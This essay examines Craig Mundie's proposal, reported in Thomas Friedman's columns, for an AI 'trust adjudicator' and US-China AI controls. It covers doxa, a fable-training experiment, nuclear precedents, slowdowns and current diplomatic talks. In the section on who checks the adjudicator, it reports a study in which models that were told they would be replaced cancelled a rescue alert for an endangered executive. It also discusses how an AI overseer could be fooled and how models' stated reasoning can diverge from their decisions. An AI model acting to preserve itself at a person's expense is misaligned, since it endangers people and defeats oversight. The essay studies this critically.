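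Mundie's use of doxa has a similar tension. The June summary equates it with cultural norms, which vary from place to place, whereas Friedman calls it a set of universal principles. According to Lang, Mundie described it at Oxford as something that societies share across cultures and rely on but can't fully put into words. If doxa varies, each country needs its own version, and someone must decide who speaks for its minorities. If it is universal, it may be too general to settle a hard case, since people who all believe in fairness still disagree about abortion and inheritance.

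The word "doxa" also has a less flattering history than Friedman suggests. Plato used it for opinion, as opposed to knowledge. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used it for beliefs that a society accepts without question, including those that make its inequalities look natural. A machine that learned the doxa of 1850 would have learned many beliefs that people now reject. Mundie's adjudicator would therefore need a way to revise its doxa, and somebody with the authority to do it.

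### The 200 fables

Friedman reports that about six months before the column, Mundie and several colleagues tried to teach a large language model beliefs that people rarely write down as rules. They gave it some basic training in moral reasoning using 200 fables from two countries, as one would teach a young child who knows nothing about legal codes. Friedman says he learned not to lie from the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, and he thinks fables condense complex truths into a form that machines can absorb.

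Mundie called it a small experiment that "showed promise". Friedman does not name the countries, the model or the colleagues, or report how they tested the model or what it got right. Mundie and his colleagues do not appear to have published the work.

If the fables were as short as most of Aesop's, 200 of them would contain only about as much text as a novella. The team must therefore have started with a model already trained on other text, which probably included many fables. To show that the fable training worked, they would need to test the model on the same moral problems before and after, and compare the result with training on 200 stories that had no moral. They would also need to choose the fables carefully, because many traditional ones reward cunning.

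Others support the general idea. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk in which Jacob Steinhardt, the head of the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed creating large collections of examples of AIs behaving well, so that future models would learn to do the same. He too compared this to telling children moral fables, but his examples would show AIs acting as people want them to, which is closer to the adjudicator's job than a fable is.

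### Who checks the adjudicator?

Mundie shows that people are too slow to approve every action an AI takes, but not that another AI would do it reliably. Friedman himself describes an experiment that should worry anyone planning to build the overseer from today's models. Researchers working with Anthropic told leading models that an executive was about to replace them with a model that had different goals. They then told the models that the executive was unconscious in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels, and that a rescue alert had gone out, which the models could cancel. The models had instructions to cancel only false alarms, but more than half of them cancelled this alert.

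Friedman uses the result to show why AI needs supervision. The result also shows that models can break a clear rule when they have a reason to. An adjudicator might have such a reason if it learned that its owners planned to replace it. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes understanding which actions are right from being disposed to take them, since a model may have one without the other. Fables and laws could therefore teach the adjudicator what is right without making it reliable.

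Testing that understanding is hard. Developers might check whether the adjudicator reaches the same verdicts as people, but Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that such tests may not measure the moral reasoning that real use requires. Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center found that models can appear to wrestle with a moral dilemma while making uniform decisions. Uniformity might be good in an adjudicator, because people want like cases treated alike. But an inspector would rely on the model's explanations to find out why it had blocked something, and those explanations could describe a struggle that had no effect on the decision. In a later interview with the Ash Center, the researchers concluded that AI should "augment human moral reasoning, not replace it", but an adjudicator that ruled on every action would mostly replace it.

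Mundie has some replies. He told Thoman that developers could build special AIs and fine-tune them to concentrate on protecting human civilisation. An AI with one narrow job should be easier to test than a general assistant, and its makers could give it less freedom to act. Lang reports that Mundie also complained at Oxford that people forgive human errors, such as those of drivers, but expect AI to be infallible. His complaint is fair when applied to average error rates, but human drivers make different mistakes at different times, whereas copies of one adjudicator would share the same weakness. Anyone who found a way to fool it could use the trick on every device in the system.

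Philipp Koralus, one of the two professors who responded to Mundie at Oxford, made a related objection. Mundie had spoken in favour of a single AI that would combine the wisdom and values of the masses. Koralus answered that collective intelligence comes from many independent people adapting to their surroundings, so citizens should have their own AI advisers rather than one philosopher king. Mundie conceded that many developers would compete under his architecture and that one AI was unlikely to rule without rivals. He also accepted open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify, but only with some policing through technical controls. His reply allows for competition among the AIs being checked, but the speaker in MacFie's post still wanted everyone to build "one mechanism" to check them. Several independently built adjudicators would be safer, provided that someone had decided what to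 do when they disagreed.

Christopher Summerfield, the other professor, asked how an AI could follow human values without the senses and instincts through which people recognise them. Mundie's answer was doxa, which specifies the values the machine should apply but does not explain how it would notice that a situation was cruel or unfair.

People could still check the adjudicator the way regulators check an aircraft's autopilot. People are too slow to supervise each decision, but they can test the system before anyone uses it, review a sample of its decisions afterwards and withdraw it if it fails. This would make Mundie's plan more credible, though it would mean giving up the claim that only AI can regulate AI.

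### The idea reaches Stanford

On 20 January 2026, Mundie and Friedman discussed the idea at Stanford with John Hennessy, a former president of the university and the chair of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Stanford's announcement, *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization*, promised a discussion of "a new technical and normative framework" for trust in AI. It said the framework had grown out of conversations with leaders in the United States, Europe and China and was now part of a new Stanford initiative across several departments to research AI trust frameworks. It also mentioned that Mundie still advises Microsoft, which sells many of the products an adjudicator would have to check.

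The announcement invited the audience to take part in the project, but the initiative does not appear to have published a design or test results. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026), a short account written after the event, refers more cautiously to the frameworks "needed" to establish trust.

*Thomas Friedman and Craig Mundie on AI* (2026) describes how Starling Lab, a Stanford laboratory and one of Mundie's hosts, uses cryptography to seal information from the moment of capture so that people can verify it later. Mundie's adjudicator could use similar methods to sign the actions it approves. The signature would prove that the adjudicator had approved an action and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the approval was correct.

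## What governments and companies should do, and how soon

Mundie's argument for acting quickly starts with Kissinger's comparison of the personal computer to the printing press. Printing took 300 years to transform European society, and Kissinger doubted that institutions could adjust gracefully to a change that was coming much faster. Mundie retold this on Top Traders Unplugged and applied it to AI. He said Kissinger used to tell Chinese and American leaders that history would judge them by how well they prepared their societies for AI. Mundie complained that the news covers preparations for hurricanes and wars but hardly ever preparations for AI.

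Mundie told Marketplace that governments have a window that is "not all that long", though he didn't say how long. In that time, he said, they must give up "local optimization", in which each country seeks its own advantage, and agree on how to control AI for everyone's benefit. He worried about three kinds of misuse. People already use AI to spread misinformation that can affect how democracies work. Authoritarian governments can use it to watch and control their citizens. He also expected war to shift from bombs and missiles towards cyberattacks, which he thought were the more likely way to disable a whole society.

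An international agreement would help with some of the three more than others. Any government could be the victim of a cyberattack, so every government has some reason to accept limits. But a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens benefits from doing so and has little reason to agree to give up that power.

### The nuclear precedent

Mundie's model for controlling AI is nuclear non-proliferation, the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He told Marketplace that the great powers built the weapons first and only later realised that, if the weapons spread, nobody could keep track of what others might do with them. This led to what he called a "70-year-old regime" of controls. The dates are less encouraging than he implies, because the United States dropped the first atomic bombs in 1945 and countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in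 1968. At that pace, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, countries would start signing an AI treaty in 2045.

McCarty Carino pointed out to Mundie that governments had controlled nuclear technology from the top, while private companies are building AI and some models are open source. Friedman similarly writes in his 2025 column that a few nuclear states could negotiate limits with each other, but AI companies answer to shareholders and customers, and anyone can gain access to AI through open-source models. In the same column, Mundie compares the spread of AI to "handing out nuclear weapons on street corners".

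AI is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually takes a large plant that inspectors can look for. Training a leading AI model similarly takes a large data centre full of specialised chips. But the finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Controls like those on nuclear weapons could therefore work while a company is training a model, but they would mostly fail once somebody had published or stolen it.

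The threat of retaliation also does little to deter small criminal groups, which have no power grid to lose. In Friedman's May 2026 New York Times column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, Mundie says that the United States and China have long planted malware in each other's systems. "They had recreated mutually assured destruction," he says, because each knew that if it attacked the other's power grid, the other could do the same.

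AI risk may be more like a disease than a bomb. Yang (2026) recommends treating it that way in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. The NonZero Newsletter compares the problem to a pandemic, in which the United States and China can both lose and so both have a selfish reason to cooperate.

### Would a shutdown have to bind everyone?

*Genesis* says near its end that a world with no artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be better than a world with even one AGI that is not aligned with humans. McCarty Carino asked Mundie why people shouldn't then just shut down AI development. He replied that unless you could guarantee that every actor on the planet had stopped, "it's a lost cause". He preferred a trust system that would show who was willing to cooperate. Governments could then use their economic power against the rest and "at least try to slow down the emergence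 of uncontrolled activities".

Mundie holds a shutdown to a higher standard than his own plan, because he expects a shutdown to be perfect but his plan only has to slow down those who refuse to join. If slowing them down is worthwhile, a partial or temporary slowdown might be worthwhile too. It would need to cover only the few companies and countries close to building the most capable systems, and inspectors could check the largest data centres. It could give people time to build the trust system that Mundie says is missing, though it would not prevent AGI for ever.

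His argument is stronger if only one country stops. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. American companies could lose their lead if they stopped for longer than that and Chinese companies did not.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a limited slowdown. He opposed a general pause but called for laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Asia Society estimates that the entire American lead is about that long, but companies could continue other work in the meantime.

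Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their estimate supports Mundie's view that a company that stops alone achieves little. But a rule for every American developer could achieve much more, especially if China matched it, without binding every actor in the world.

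Such a deal would still be hard to get. Shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the two countries might cooperate on the most dangerous risks. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, also thought neither country was ready to slow down.

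### A zone of trusted AI

Mundie wants the United States and China to begin with three working groups, which Friedman describes in the 2025 column:

- A technical group would work out how to apply the trust adjudicator across different models and platforms.
- A legal group would draft the rules for adopting it within and between countries.
- A diplomatic group would persuade other countries to join and find ways to protect members from those that refused.

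The result would be a "zone of trusted AI". Anyone who wanted to trade with its members or connect to their AI would have to comply with its principles.

Friedman expects trade to push the two governments towards this. His example is TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Trump tried to force its owner to sell it in 2020 because it collected so much data on Americans. Friedman argues that once every product contains AI that collects data, every product will arouse the same suspicion. He told economists in Beijing he had dreamed that it was 2030 and that America could sell China only soybeans, while China could sell America only soy sauce.

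This gives a carmaker or medical device company a good reason to accept inspections, which would keep foreign markets open to it. A criminal gang has no such reason, because it sells nothing to the zone and can run a copied model on rented computers. The zone could make trade safer while doing much less about the hackers and terrorists that Friedman also wants it to stop.

Other countries might also resent the terms. The adjudicator would apply their own laws at home, but countries that joined late would have had no part in designing it, and those that stayed out could lose access to the world's two largest economies. Friedman admits that the project may be impossible.

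### Industry first, or governments first?

Mundie gave companies a bigger role in his September 2025 conversation with Faggella on The Trajectory (*Co-Evolution with AI*). They discussed how governance could grow from the bottom up, as commercial pressure led companies in different countries to work together. In Friedman's column of the same month, Washington and Beijing would set the terms and companies would have to meet them.

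The two approaches could be stages of one plan. Companies that sell AI abroad might build shared checks because their customers demand them, and governments could later make those checks compulsory. Payment cards offer a partial precedent. In 2004 the big card companies agreed on a common security standard, and shops that ignored it risked penalties or losing the ability to take cards. But fraud was costing the card companies money, while an AI developer has less reason to prevent harm to strangers, such as a cyberattack on a hospital that has never bought its products.

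Before *Genesis* came out, Mundie argued for letting companies build AI before governments regulated it. "It's hard to think through regulations before you've built anything," he told Worth, at a time when he thought AI was not yet truly dangerous. By April 2026 he was warning that the newest models could put major cyberattacks within anyone's reach. By his own reasoning, governments should no longer put off regulation.

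Schmidt has put more emphasis on rivalry. *How the U.S. Can Lead* (Schmidt, 2025) describes several overlapping races, beginning with the one between the United States and China, and says AGI could change the global balance of power. Earlier that year, he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They also drew on nuclear history but relied more on deterrence, in which a country that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Like Mundie, they wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. But Mundie wants the two powers to build a system together, whereas Schmidt and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to restrain each country.

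### Faster adoption, and how worried China is

On Top Traders Unplugged in March 2026, Mundie said that the United States was not helping itself by "wringing its hands" over long-term risks. He wanted it to encourage AI adoption "at the maximum possible rate". He blamed sensational media coverage and poor planning by government. He admired China for applying AI as fast and widely as it could without waiting for AGI.

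This is hard to reconcile with his call for treaty-like controls. He could mean that people should adopt today's tools quickly while governments restrict the most powerful new models. That would be a reasonable policy, since a hospital doesn't need superintelligence to read scans, but Mundie did not make the distinction in the interview. His plan also makes fast adoption expensive. If every AI-enabled system must eventually contain an adjudicator, those installed before the adjudicator is ready will need to be refitted or replaced.

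Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, sees a similar conflict in American policy. In the council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), he says that policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, goals that partly conflict. He agrees with Mundie about the value of adoption, since he thinks the race may depend more on which country puts AI to work than on which builds the smartest model first.

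Mundie's descriptions of China also varied. In the 2025 column, Friedman reports that Mundie often sensed in their unofficial dialogue that the Chinese were "far more worried about AI's downsides" than many people in American industry or government. On Top Traders Unplugged, Mundie said that China did not have the same focus on long-term risks.

Perhaps Chinese experts are worried and the Chinese public is not. That would fit the polls Mundie went on to mention, but it doesn't fully explain the difference, because he based the second statement partly on his experience of the expert dialogue too, and he said the Chinese government shared the public's enthusiasm. He may also have had different risks in mind, since "downsides" can include crime and unrest as well as the loss of human control.

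Mundie recalled that 30-odd per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably, compared with a figure in the high 80s in China. He was probably thinking of a poll that Edelman, a public relations firm, published in November 2025. It found that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index reported, 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States thought AI products did more good than harm. The gap is large on both questions, though some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Neither poll shows what Chinese experts think, or whether American journalism caused the gap, as Mundie believes.

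### What he urged after Claude Mythos

Mundie's advice became more specific in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it to only about 40 organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. Friedman (2026), in *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, reports three steps that Mundie wanted governments and companies to take urgently:

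1. Release such models only to the most responsible governments and companies.
2. Use the time gained to give defenders the tools to fix the software that runs key infrastructure, before hackers get the same capabilities.
3. Work with China and other responsible countries to build protected spaces inside public and private networks, and move critical services into them.

In the May column, Mundie said the United States and China should lead in controlling who gets these systems, because their companies had built them first. He compared the situation to the 1970s, when the two countries cooperated because both feared the Soviet Union. He thought the new threat should bring them together "if only on this narrow issue".

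These proposals are much narrower than the trust architecture, and neither column mentions the adjudicator. They are easier to carry out, but the first step gained little time. On 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Friedman had already warned that repairing old software, such as telephone companies' systems, would be expensive, and nine weeks is a short time to do it. That makes the protected spaces more important, but Mundie did not explain how the United States and China could both trust them.

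### Objections to the plan and to Mundie

The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the science in Friedman's columns, much of which came from Mundie. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she said training data could explain examples such as an AI "teaching itself" a language or a chatbot pursuing a hidden agenda.

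Her point about languages fairly corrects Friedman, who describes AI as having "erupted into existence". It applies less to Mundie, who told Friedman that the model had learned to translate by absorbing text in several languages. As for hidden agendas, a model that blocks a rescue because it has read stories about scheming machines is still dangerous. The explanation matters for deciding how to fix the model, but the model still needs supervision.

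A much more hostile critic, flyingpenguin, attacked Mundie's credentials in *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a blog post about the April column. The post lists the bankruptcy of Alliant and a series of Microsoft products that failed or declined under him, including WebTV and the Pocket PC. flyingpenguin concedes that Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, overruled some strategy recommendations. A poor record with consumer products doesn't show that Mundie is wrong about arms control.

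The blogger's complaint about Friedman's method is more serious. Friedman calls Mundie his technology tutor, and in the April column he relies on no other independent expert to interpret Anthropic's announcement. A cybersecurity specialist with no part in the plan could have told readers how new the threat was and whether the three steps would work.

The United States can propose cooperation with China while restricting its access to advanced chips, although the same post calls this contradictory. The United States negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union while its allies helped it keep advanced technology out of Soviet hands. Friedman and Mundie argued similarly in 2025 that the United States and China should compete for the best AI and cooperate on preventing the worst outcomes. Chip controls may still make a deal harder, because Chinese leaders could suspect that American safety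 proposals are another way to hold China back.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have taken some steps in the direction Mundie wanted. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. They held the first dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), which fits Friedman's prediction that trade would force AI onto the agenda.

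Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both statements. The White House used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far more intelligent than people.

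In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Nine days after Bessent spoke, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

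Mundie's diplomatic track has therefore begun, and an exchange of testing methods would be a modest start on the technical one. The governments have not announced a legal working group, a shared adjudicator or a zone of trusted AI. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.
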